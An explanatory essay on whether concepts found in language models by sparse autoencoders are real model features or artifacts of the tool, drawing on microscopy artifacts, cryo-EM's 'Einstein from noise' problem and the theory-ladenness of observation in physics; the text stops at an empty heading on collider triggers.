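# Instrument artifacts and theory-ladenness in finding concepts inside AI models

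## What a concept-finding tool does, and why its output may not be the model's own

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside it until the predictions are good. Nobody sets those numbers by hand, and nobody knows quite how the finished model works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that takes such networks apart to find out. In much of its recent work, researchers look for concepts by running an analysis tool over a model's internal activity. The tool returns thousands of candidates, such as "legal citation" or "percentage sign". Researchers disagree about how far those candidates belong to the model and how far the tool produces them.

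### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for that token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list passed from one layer to the next has 2,304 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in 2,304-dimensional space.

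In many layers, each number in an activation corresponds to a neuron. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many do not, so the obvious method of reading an activation one number at a time often fails to identify a single concept. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The neuron was not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share, because images built to excite it contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets side by side. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. When a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the analyst has 25 possible connections to disentangle.

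The usual explanation starts from the idea of a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model itself represents, whether or not any tool finds it. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. The further the activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present, and when several features are present their arrows add up:

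x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each f is a feature's direction and each a is that feature's strength. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) separate a weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts work this way) from a strong one (all do). They find good support for the weak version and cite work showing that the strong one is false for some models.

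A second hypothesis, superposition, holds that models store more features than they have dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store many extra features, though with some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in several others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere with each other.

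Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a miniature network that had to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, no longer all at right angles. The researchers knew the right answer because they had built the five features into the data, but nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against. They also warned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

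Researchers also don't agree on what counts as a feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three working definitions without committing firmly to any. A philosophical paper, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), takes features to be activation patterns open to interpretation, which makes the interpreter part of the definition.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

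If both hypotheses hold, the analyst has to work out the directions and strengths that produced a large set of activations. There are far more unknowns than numbers, but sparsity makes the task solvable. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, pointed out that this task is the same as sparse dictionary learning, an older mathematical problem of finding a set of directions such that a few of them are enough to rebuild each data point.

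The standard tool for the job is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study, which itself stays fixed. The SAE has two parts. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list z:

z = g(Wx + b)

Each entry of z is a latent, the tool's candidate for a feature. The matrix W holds one row of weights per latent, and multiplying that row by x measures how well the activation matches the latent's pattern. The number b raises or lowers the bar, and the function g sets most of the results to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the few latents that remain:

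x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent, and the columns together form the dictionary. The vector c is a constant offset. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to the sum of the sizes of all the latents, multiplied by λ. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, an SAE could reproduce its input without separating anything.

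For example, an activation might be x = (3, 4), and a dictionary might have three latents with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder's rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), with b = (0, 0, −4) and c = 0. Then Wx + b = (3, 4, −0.5). If g turns negative numbers into zero, z = (3, 4, 0). The decoder computes 3A + 4B = (3, 4), which matches x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 for the error plus 0.1 × 7 for the penalty, or 0.7.

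But five times C also equals (3, 4). An encoder with the output z = (0, 0, 5) would rebuild the activation just as perfectly, for a loss of only 0.5, so the penalty favours C on this activation. Suppose the model had computed two separate features, A for French text and B for a question. The tool would then report a single latent, "question in French", and the reconstruction would not reveal the merger. Over a whole training set, the outcome depends on how often French and questions occur together, and on whether the dictionary has room for C.

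The loss has no term for meaning or for how the model later uses the activation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) spells out the additional premise that a tool that rebuilds activations well from few latents will find the model's true directions. This premise may be right, but training does not test it.

### What the analyst chooses

Before any latent appears, somebody has to fix the settings. The table shows how two groups did it.

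| Setting | Bricken and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the activations | A layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model | Middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, 2,304 dimensions |
| Dictionary size | 512 to 131,072 latents; closest study of 4,096 | 73,728 latents |
| Sparsity | Penalty on the size of the latents | 80 to 320 latents active per token |
| Function g | ReLU | ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK |
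| Training data | 8 billion activations | 500 million tokens of web text |

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. JumpReLU lets a number through only if it exceeds a threshold learned for each latent during training. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and discards the others, which fixes the sparsity directly. BatchTopK applies the same rule across a batch of tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. The last choice is the seed, the number that determines the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that changing only the seed replaces a large part of the dictionary.

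Choosing an SAE over other dictionary-learning methods involves a judgement about the model. Bricken and colleagues decided against some stronger algorithms partly because they worried that these might recover information from the activations that the model cannot access. Because an SAE is designed much like a layer of the model, they expected it to be about as good at separating features.

Other tools make other assumptions. Principal component analysis (PCA) assumes that the important directions are perpendicular and are those along which activations vary most. It can never return more directions than there are dimensions, so it cannot undo superposition. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions along which the data are least bell-shaped, because a direction with a meaning should be quiet on most tokens and respond strongly to a few. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, revived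 ICA for language models largely because SAEs take so much computing power to train. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Many researchers therefore work with dictionaries that somebody else trained, using the settings that person chose.

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it to predict a layer's output from its input. This assumes that a wide layer with few active units can replace the dense original, and the latents are, strictly speaking, parts of the replacement. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several layers or on two models at once. It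 treats a feature as the same in two places if the feature is active on the same inputs in both, even if its direction differs.

### Labels and scores

A trained dictionary is a set of numbered directions without names. Shu and colleagues divide the methods for naming them into two groups. Input-based methods name a latent by what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common. Output-based methods use the words that the latent's direction would make the model more likely to produce. For one latent in the survey, the output words include "food", "consumer" and "products", and a strongly activating passage concerns the cooking of starch. On this evidence, "food", "consumer goods" and "food preparation" are all sensible labels. A person or, more often now, another language model chooses among them.

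Researchers then judge the result by four kinds of score. Explained variance measures reconstruction:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect copies, and 0 means that the tool does no better than guessing the mean every time. A related and harsher test puts the rebuilt activations back into the model and watches its predictions. Sharkey and colleagues cite the case of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents, where the damage was equivalent to training the model with a tenth of the computing power.

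A label-prediction score tests the labels given to latents. A language model receives a label and a mixture of passages, and predicts which ones activate the latent. Paulo and Belrose did this with 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per latent, and the average score across a dictionary of about 32,000 latents was 0.72. A label about percent symbols scored 0.95. Probing starts from a concept people have already chosen, such as positive sentiment, and tests whether a simple classifier can detect it from a handful of latents. Editing tests whether changing the latents changes the model's output in the intended respect without changing it in others.

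None of these scores compares a latent with the model's own feature, because that feature isn't available for comparison. Editing comes closest because it involves the model's behaviour. A high label-prediction score shows only that the name fits the latent, so the latent may still not match a feature of the model.

### Where a reported latent can come from

If a tool reports a latent labelled "refusal of harmful requests", the model may have such a feature and use it to decide how to answer. But the text used in the analysis also matters. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lack a good latent for refusal, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. The tool may also have merged two features because its sparsity penalty favoured reporting them as one. And the labeller may have read a dozen passages full of apologies and written "refusal"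 where "polite opening" would have fit equally well. All four sources can contribute to a single labelled latent.

An artifact is a reported structure that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis rather than the thing studied. Paulo and Belrose describe a known pattern in which a latent for words starting with L does not activate on "lion" because a separate latent for "lion" activates instead. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two, so training favors this exception. If the model still represents the initial L of "lion", the exception is an artifact.

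Inductive bias is whatever in a method's design leads it to produce some answers rather than others that fit the data equally well. Every method has some, and it can help. In one of their artificial tests, Korznikov and colleagues found that the TopK variant recovered nearly all the planted directions, while three other variants recovered almost none. They attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active latents, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

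In the philosophy of science, an observation is theory-laden if it depends on theoretical assumptions, whether held by the observer or built into the instrument. A particle detector has such assumptions built in when it keeps only the events its designers thought worth recording. An SAE has the linear representation hypothesis built in. If a model encodes a feature along a curve, the SAE can only represent it as a collection of straight directions or miss it, and a researcher who looks only at the latents cannot tell that this has happened.

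Bricken and colleagues themselves asked whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features, or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They left the question open, though they thought that similar latents in different models pointed towards the former.

Interpretability researchers have long compared their tools to the microscope. OpenAI even named its website for browsing the neurons of vision models "Microscope". In 2020, before SAEs became the standard tool, Olah and colleagues compared their field to biology after Robert Hooke published the first picture of a cell. They argued that a qualitative discovery can start a science, and they modelled their three claims about neural networks on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly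 wrong.

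## How biologists told microscope artifacts from real structures

Schwann's theory of how cells form was wrong, but the objects it described were real. Microscopists have also described objects that their own lenses or chemicals had created. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often called the founder of the study of tissues, banned microscopes from his laboratory. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, considers the ban sensible for its time. The lenses focused red and blue light at different points, so a sharp image in one colour was overlaid on a blurred image in the other. Even in the 1860s, biologists were debating whether globules produced by the microscope were part of living material.

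Better lenses ended that debate, but the electron microscope brought new ones in the twentieth century, because specimens for it needed much harsher preparation.

### The mesosome

An electron microscope works in a vacuum, and its beam gets through only very thin specimens. To look inside a bacterium in the 1950s, a technician killed it with a chemical fixative such as osmium tetroxide, which hardens the cell's structures, then replaced its water with a solvent, embedded it in plastic and cut it into slices. In 1953 George Chapman and James Hillier saw bodies in such slices at the edge of the cell, where the membrane folded inwards. They called these "peripheral bodies", and the name "mesosome" followed in 1960.

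During the 1960s biologists proposed several functions for mesosomes, including building the wall between dividing cells, helping to copy the chromosome and producing energy. The energy idea drew on an analogy with mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of animal and plant cells, which also have folded membranes. The chromosome idea was encouraged by a theory from François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin, who had suggested that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell membrane, so that the growing membrane pulls the two copies apart. In the memoir *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a former student at the Amsterdam electron microscopy laboratory recalls that slices often showed mesosomes touching the DNA. The laboratory's director, Woutera van Iterson, thought that DNA threads running towards the membrane in another bacterium confirmed the model.

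Nanne Nanninga, who worked in the same laboratory, began using a different technique, freeze-fracture, around 1967. The microscopist freezes the cell, cracks it open, coats the broken surface with metal, and images the metal replica with an electron microscope. The technique doesn't require a fixative. Nanninga reports in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* that freeze-fractured cells of *Bacillus subtilis* showed no mesosomes, but that mesosomes appeared in cells treated with the fixative osmium tetroxide before freezing.

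Freeze-fracture did show mesosomes in cells treated with the fixative, so an inability to detect them could not explain why they were missing from unfixed cells. Since the two preparations differed only in the use of fixative, the obvious explanation was that the fixative made the folds.

Other microbiologists were slow to accept this. Nanninga recalls disbelief at conferences and sometimes open hostility. The 1971 paper ended by saying that "some care is needed in drawing conclusions" about mesosomes in chemically fixed cells, which Nanninga now says softened a stronger opinion. In 1976 Silva and colleagues published extensive experiments on how the structures varied with chemical fixation, and by the late 1970s many microbiologists suspected that fixation produced them by damaging the membrane. Rapid-freezing methods for preserving cells then improved, and by the mid to late 1980s most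 of the field had concluded that living cells have no mesosomes. A few researchers still think the evidence is inconclusive.

The folds were real structures. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont* reports very similar ones in *B. subtilis* after treatment with a toxic compound, and few signs of them in untreated cells. An artifact can therefore be physically present in the specimen, and the error is to attribute it to the healthy cell. Similarly, a latent can exist without matching any feature of the model, and the error is to attribute it to the model.

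### What settled it? Three philosophers disagree

A finding is robust when several methods whose errors are independent detect the same thing. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome is a counterexample to using robustness to tell real structures from artifacts. As *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarises his case, electron microscopists spent about 15 years treating images of specimens prepared by a variety of techniques as support for mesosomes, then decided that mesosomes were artifacts. If agreement between techniques were a good sign of reality, they should have been right the first time. Rasmussen thought that microscopists had not followed any clear rule of evidence, and that their standards shifted as the research went on.

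Sylvia Culp replied in *Defending Robustness* that, on a fuller reading of the research literature, the more robust body of data ended up counting against the mesosome, and that the microscopists were justified in using it as evidence against the mesosome. She developed the general point in a 1995 paper on what she called data-technique circles, in which a researcher may trust a technique because it gives the expected data, and trust the data because they come from that technique. To avoid this circularity, she proposed using several techniques that depend on different theoretical assumptions. Each is theory-laden, but a mistaken assumption in one should not produce the same result in the others.

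Robert Hudson offered a third account in *Mesosomes* (1999). On this view microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning". They first argued that a particular procedure was reliable and then believed what it showed, roughly as follows:

1. Procedure P gives true reports about membranes.
2. P reports no mesosomes in unfixed cells.
3. So unfixed cells probably have no mesosomes.

This argument doesn't require different methods to agree. Only its first premise needs defending, for instance by showing that freezing disturbs a membrane less than osmium does. Rasmussen replied to critics in 2001 that the methods themselves had been changing. Hudson reread the same research articles and found a constant pattern of reasoning in them.

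Rasmussen's case is a serious problem for anyone who applies robustness by counting techniques, but less of a problem for robustness as defined above. Preparations that differ in many ways may still share a chemical fixative, and if the fixative makes the folds, ten such preparations provide little more evidence than one. But Culp's answer requires microscopists to already know something about which steps could create the structure, because otherwise they can't tell whether two methods have independent errors. This is the knowledge that Hudson puts first. Nanninga got this knowledge directly, by adding and removing one step.

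### The Golgi apparatus, a real structure under suspicion

Biologists have also mistaken real structures for artifacts. In 1898 Camillo Golgi treated nerve cells with silver salts and saw a dark network inside them, now called the Golgi apparatus. Many biologists reasonably doubted it was real for the next half-century, because the staining was unreliable, the structure looked like a net in some cells and like scattered plates in others, and it was very hard to see in a living cell. In 1949 George Palade and Albert Claude, leading early electron microscopists, argued that it was an artifact. They thought that preparing the cell turned its fatty droplets into layered figures, which then took up the stain.

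The electron microscope soon reversed this opinion. In 1954 Albert Dalton and Marie Felix published images of a distinctive stack of flattened membrane sacs where the stain had shown the apparatus. In the 1960s Palade, who had once dismissed the structure, helped to establish its function. He and James Jamieson gave cells a short pulse of radioactive amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and tracked the radioactivity. They found that newly made proteins passed through the Golgi region on their way out of the cell.

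Before 1954, the evidence for the Golgi apparatus was in some respects weaker than the evidence for the mesosome. The Golgi apparatus changed shape with the cell and the preparation method, whereas mesosomes appeared regularly in well-prepared slices and had several plausible functions. If biologists had rejected every structure that varied with the method, they would have rejected the Golgi apparatus, which is real. Accepting whatever looked clear and useful would also have been a mistake, because the mesosome was an artifact. The variation showed only that the preparation affected the image, and biologists had to investigate separately whether it created the structure or made it visible.

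### Hacking on seeing with a microscope

Biologists believe in many structures that nobody has seen with the naked eye. Hacking defended this belief in a 1981 article, "Do We See Through a Microscope?", and made the same arguments in *Microscopes*. His main example concerns platelets, the small bodies in blood that help it clot. A low-powered electron microscope shows dark dots inside them, called dense bodies because they block electrons without any staining. The dots might have been an artifact of the electron microscope, and Richard Skaer, who taught Hacking in the laboratory, expected to prove that they were.

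The test used a fluorescence microscope, which makes a specimen glow and records the light. Skaer mounted slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, took electron images, and then prepared the most striking slices for fluorescence. Skaer used the letters to match the same part of the same cell in both images. The dots had the same arrangement in both, and within five minutes of looking at the finished images Skaer knew the suspicion had been wrong.

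Hacking calls the reasoning behind this the argument from coincidence. Electron transmission and fluorescence are almost unrelated physical processes. If each produced its own artifacts, it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for those artifacts to repeatedly form identical patterns. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of what dense bodies are or do. It also doesn't require every instrument to agree. Hacking notes that some techniques don't show dense bodies at all, but that is a much smaller problem than if two techniques showed them in different places.

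The argument also bears on theory-ladenness. Hacking holds that a microscope image can be more trustworthy than the optical theory behind it. He points out that people believed much of what they saw before Ernst Abbe explained in 1873 how a microscope forms an image, and many of their observations survived even though their theory was wrong. Physicists likewise kept trusting an instrument's pictures of molecules after learning that the pictures recorded diffraction, the bending of waves around an object, rather than shadows. Hacking concludes that one needs theory to build a microscope but not to use one, and that the theory concerns light rather than cells. Optical theory makes no claim about whether platelets have dots, whereas the assumptions built into an SAE concern the features it is meant to find.

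Hacking also argues from how the grid is made. A manufacturer draws a large grid in pen and ink, shrinks it photographically and deposits metal on the result. The squares and letters are then too small to make out with the naked eye, but we know their structure because people made them, and almost any microscope shows them correctly. Hacking thinks that to doubt this, one would have to believe that the physical processes behind a dozen kinds of microscope had conspired to produce the same false image.

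Intervening in a cell gives biologists further reason to trust what they see through a microscope. A biologist can push a fine glass needle through a cell wall, inject fluid into a chosen part of the cell, and watch the fluid leave the needle's tip. The plunger is large enough to turn by hand, so the biologist knows what should happen and when. Researchers who change a latent and watch the model's output rely on a similar idea. Hacking does not rely on any one of these grounds alone. Biochemistry also has to confirm that the structures are chemically distinct, and even agreement can be wrong, as when several people looking at a dark patch on a hot road from different angles all mistake a mirage for a puddle.

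Hacking's main opponent was Bas van Fraassen, who holds that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only its claims about observable things. Something is observable if a person could perceive it unaided under the right conditions. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could travel close enough to see them, whereas a platelet is too small for anyone to see unaided. Van Fraassen replied to Hacking in 1985, in the collection *Images of Science*. He objected that the argument from coincidence assumes that a persistent similarity between images must have a true explanation, which an empiricist need not grant. He also objected that saying we *made* the grid that way already assumes the shrinking worked as intended at a scale nobody can see, which was the point in dispute. In later work he compared microscope images to rainbows, which are public, predictable and easy to photograph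 although there is no coloured arch in the sky.

Few biologists would doubt that platelets exist because of these replies, and the reply to the grid argument requires a certainty that nobody has about ordinary manufacturing either. The reply to the argument from coincidence has a more practical version that does not depend on van Fraassen's philosophy. If a laboratory adjusts its second microscope until the pictures match those from the first, the match isn't evidence that the structure is real, because the adjustment explains it. Skaer hoped that fluorescence microscopy would not reproduce the dense bodies, and it had not been tuned to do so, so the test avoided this problem.

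### Einstein from noise

In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), the analysis alone can create an artifact, whereas in the cases so far the suspected source was a chemical or a lens. Researchers freeze many copies of a molecule in a thin layer of ice and photograph them with a weak electron beam, because a strong one would destroy them. Each picture is mostly noise. To bring out the molecule, software compares each picture with a template, shifts or rotates the picture until it best matches, and averages the aligned pictures.

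Shatsky and colleagues showed in 2009 that aligning images to a template and averaging them can reproduce the template even when the images contain no molecule. They aligned 1,000 images of pure white noise to a photograph of Albert Einstein, and the average looked like Einstein. *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM* reproduces the demonstration. Richard Henderson made the example famous in 2013 in a warning to the field, "Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy".

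A template of two pixels is enough to show why this happens. Let the left pixel be bright and the right one dark, (1, −1), and let the only permitted shift be to swap the two. Here are four noise images:

(0.3, −1.1), (−0.8, 0.5), (1.2, 1.6), (−0.4, −0.9)

Their plain average is (0.075, 0.025), which is close to nothing. To align them, the software swaps the pixels whenever that improves the match, and so it always puts the brighter one on the left:

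(0.3, −1.1), (0.5, −0.8), (1.6, 1.2), (−0.4, −0.9)

The average is now (0.5, −0.4), a fainter copy of the template. The software used the template to position each pixel value but did not alter any of the values.

Adding more images makes the false pattern clearer. If the noise is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the brighter of two pixels is about 0.56 and that of the darker is −0.56, so the average approaches (0.56, −0.56) however many images are used. The random error on each pixel shrinks with the square root of the number of images, from about 0.08 with 100 images to 0.008 with 10,000. A researcher who takes a clean, stable average as a sign of success will therefore become more confident in the false pattern with every batch.

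Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2024), in *Einstein from Noise*, worked out the mathematics for templates of any length. Write x for the template, n₁ to n_M for the M noise images, and T_ℓ for a shift by ℓ places. The match between the final average x̂ and the template is then

⟨x̂, x⟩ = (1/M) Σᵢ max over ℓ of ⟨nᵢ, T_ℓ x⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying two images pixel by pixel and adding up the results. The score for any single shift averages zero because the noise is independent of the template. But the software keeps the highest score from many shifts, and that score is positive on average. Its average increases with the number of shifts the software can try. Under certain conditions on the template, it grows like the square root of the logarithm of the number of pixels.

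This explains why the average resembles the template at all. To explain why it looks like a face, Balanov and colleagues treat an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall), and the phases largely determine edges and outlines. As the number of images M grows, the phases of the averaged noise converge to those of the template, the strongest waves first. The mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/M, so going from 200 images to 5,000 should cut it about 25-fold. The magnitudes need not match, so the result is recognisably Einstein but not an exact copy. For very large images that meet certain conditions, the magnitudes converge too, up to a scaling factor.

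These exact results assume particular kinds of noise. With some other kinds, the phases stop improving after a while, although Balanov and colleagues prove that the average still correlates positively with the template for a much wider range of noise. Real cryo-EM also involves three-dimensional rotations and flat projections of a solid object. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, studied a simplified model that includes both and found the same bias. The average of pure noise reproduces the template, though stretched or squeezed along its main directions. When they added a weak real signal, the average changed only in proportion to the square of the signal's strength, for sufficiently detailed templates. A signal a tenth as strong therefore makes about a hundredth of the difference, so a faint molecule in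 the data does little to correct for a wrong template.

### The HIV dispute and the noise baseline

Henderson was writing about an ongoing dispute. In 2013 Mao and colleagues had published a structure of a protein complex from the surface of HIV, and critics argued that their images might contain only noise. Heymann (2015), in *Validation of 3D EM Reconstructions*, later tested the 124,478 images that the team had released. Heymann's method uses the Einstein problem as a baseline. It aligns a limited number of the real images to the finished structure, does the same with an equal number of noise images, and compares the level of detail in the two reconstructions. Real images of a real molecule should produce more detail than noise does.

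For two undisputed datasets, one of a large limpet protein and one of a virus that infects bacteria, the real images did much better than the noise images. For HIV, the two gave closely matching results except when there were fewer than 100 images. Heymann suspects that this gap came from a difference between artificial noise and the background in real micrographs. The HIV images also fitted the structure about as well when its light and dark were reversed.

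In another part of the test, Heymann let the software align the images using only features coarser than 20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Correctly aligned images of a real molecule should still reveal finer detail, whereas noise can reproduce only the detail used in the alignment. The published structure had a claimed resolution of about 6 ångströms, but Heymann's result never got finer than 18. Heymann concluded that the images could not be distinguished from noise. The test does not show what the HIV protein looks like, but it means those images are not evidence for the published structure.

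Cryo-EM researchers also split their data in half, reconstruct the molecule from each half and compare the results. This works only if the halves are processed separately from a very coarse starting point. If both start from the same detailed template, both reconstructions can reproduce it, and their agreement then reflects the template's influence. Balanov and colleagues recommend smooth templates for this reason, along with independent reconstructions and cross-validation.

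### Checks that other fields can borrow

Each of these checks catches a particular kind of error and has its own blind spot.

| Check | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change one step and keep the rest | Freeze-fracture with and without osmium | Both versions may share another harmful step |
| Examine an object of known structure | The lettered metal grid | The real specimen may be unlike the known one |
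| Use an instrument with unrelated physics | Dense bodies under electrons and fluorescence | The second instrument may miss a real structure |
| Run the same analysis on noise | Heymann's test of the HIV images | Artificial noise may differ from the real background |
| Hold back some of the data | Alignment limited to 20 ångströms | Knowledge of the answer may leak in through the template |
| Intervene, or trace a function | Microinjection; proteins passing through the Golgi apparatus | The intervention may itself damage or alter the specimen |

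Researchers studying AI models can run a version of every one of these checks. They can change only the seed, plant known features in artificial data, compare an SAE with ICA, or analyse a network with random weights. They can also test a dictionary on text it was not trained on, or change a latent and observe how the model's behaviour changes. Some of these checks are far easier than in biology, because a model can be copied exactly and run a million times without wearing out.

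Independent checks are harder to get with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than with microscopes. A fluorescence microscope and an electron microscope share almost no physics, whereas two SAEs trained with different seeds share an architecture, a loss and a theory of what features are. The noise baseline also needs more thought. SAE training searches a huge number of possible directions for ones that make activations look sparse, so it can find some apparent sparsity by chance. This can happen even though an SAE has no template to match, unlike the procedure that produced Einstein's portrait from noise.

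## Detectors and imaging pipelines that select what can be found

Unlike Hacking's microscopists, physicists often cannot separate the theory behind an instrument from the theory of what it is meant to find. To detect a new particle or a gravitational wave, they must work out what traces it would leave, then build hardware and write software to look for those traces. Physics is therefore a closer comparison for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) than biology, and it also has several worked-out accounts of when such results still count as evidence.

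### How theory enters an observation

In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem described a visitor who walks into a laboratory and sees an iron bar swinging and a spot of light moving along a scale. The physicist there reports a measurement of a coil's electrical resistance. Inferring the resistance from the spot of light requires accepting a good deal of electrical theory. Norwood Russell Hanson introduced the phrase "theory-laden" in 1958, and Thomas Kuhn made the idea famous four years later. Hanson put it mildly: "Observation of x is shaped by prior knowledge of x" (quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)*, 2011). Votsis points out in *Theory-ladenness* that this idea covers a family of claims, which differ in what does the shaping and what gets shaped.

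Some of these claims are about perception. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of experiment, gives the example of a photograph from a cloud chamber, where charged particles leave visible trails. A trained physicist sees one particle decaying into two others, while an untrained viewer sees an upside-down V. Expectations can also mislead observers. In the 1920s, Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna watched a screen for faint flashes, a sign that bombarded elements were breaking up. They reported flashes from elements for which Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge saw none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts how Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Vienna and, without telling the assistants, switched the equipment between normal running and a setting in which no particles could reach the screen. The assistants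 reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both settings, so this single blind test exposed a serious bias.

Theory can also enter through the meaning of words. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both tested gases by adding nitric oxide over water and measuring the change in the water level. Priestley took the change as a measure of phlogiston, a substance he believed burning things release, and Lavoisier took it as a measure of oxygen. The two men still recorded the same water levels, and chemists could keep the readings after dropping phlogiston, although Kuhn feared that such differences in meaning would stop rival camps from sharing evidence.

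How much theory an instrument needs is more disputed. According to Karaca's *A Case Study in the Philosophy of Scientific Experimentation*, Michael Heidelberger distinguished causal understanding from theoretical interpretation and argued that some experiments need only causal understanding. In the 1820s, for example, André-Marie Ampère moved a magnetised needle above, below and beside a wire to learn what made the needle turn, before anyone had a developed theory of electromagnetism. Martin Carrier replied that even taking data requires a theory of observation.

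There is a similar dispute about machine learning. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, report Wolfgang Pietsch's view that learning methods are theory-laden externally, because someone has to choose variables relevant to the question, but not internally, because the methods assume nothing about how those variables depend on each other. By this standard, an SAE is internally theory-laden, because its decoder assumes that features combine by addition.

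### When the dependence is circular

Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, treat theory-ladenness as a normal part of measurement. They call reasoning from a measurement circular only when the measurement depends essentially on an assumption and the researcher uses the result as evidence for that same assumption. In an example they borrow from Franklin, using a mercury thermometer to test whether substances expand when heated would be circular, because the thermometer works only if mercury expands. The experimenter can avoid this by checking the mercury thermometer against one that works on another principle.

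Robert Millikan's measurements of electric charge on oil drops avoided the problem in another way. Millikan assumed that charge comes in equal units, but the drops could have shown a continuous spread of charges, which would have contradicted the assumption. Kosso (1998) suggests in *Observation* that a test can be objective if the theory behind the observation is independent of the theory being tested.

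By these standards, using an SAE is circular only for some purposes. Every SAE returns a set of directions, so finding them cannot support the linear representation hypothesis. The SAE's reconstruction error is better evidence, because it could be large.

### Observing the Sun's core

Theory can also make an observation possible. Matter in the Sun absorbs and re-emits the energy released as light in the core so often, over many thousands of years, that the light leaving the surface carries little information about the core. Neutrinos are particles that hardly interact with matter, so they fly straight out and reach the Earth in about eight minutes. From the late 1960s Raymond Davis detected a few of them with a tank of nearly 400,000 litres of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota mine. Occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, and Davis's team extracted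 and counted the argon atoms.

Astrophysicists called this direct observation of the Sun's core, and the philosopher Dudley Shapere argued in 1982 that they were right. On Shapere's account, scientists observe something directly when information from it reaches a suitable receptor without interference. To know that this has happened, they need theories of the source, the transmission and the receptor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests calling such heavily processed results "empirical data" rather than "observation", but scientists need the three theories whichever term they use.

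Davis found only about a third of the neutrinos that solar theory predicted. For three decades, physicists could blame the theory of the Sun, the tank, or something that happened in between. In 2001 and 2002, the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada, which could detect types of neutrino that Davis's tank could not, found the full predicted number. The neutrinos had been changing type on the way to Earth, so the mistake was in the theory of how they travel. Davis's data were sound, but physicists needed a detector with different limits to interpret them.

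### Triggers at the Large Hadron Collider

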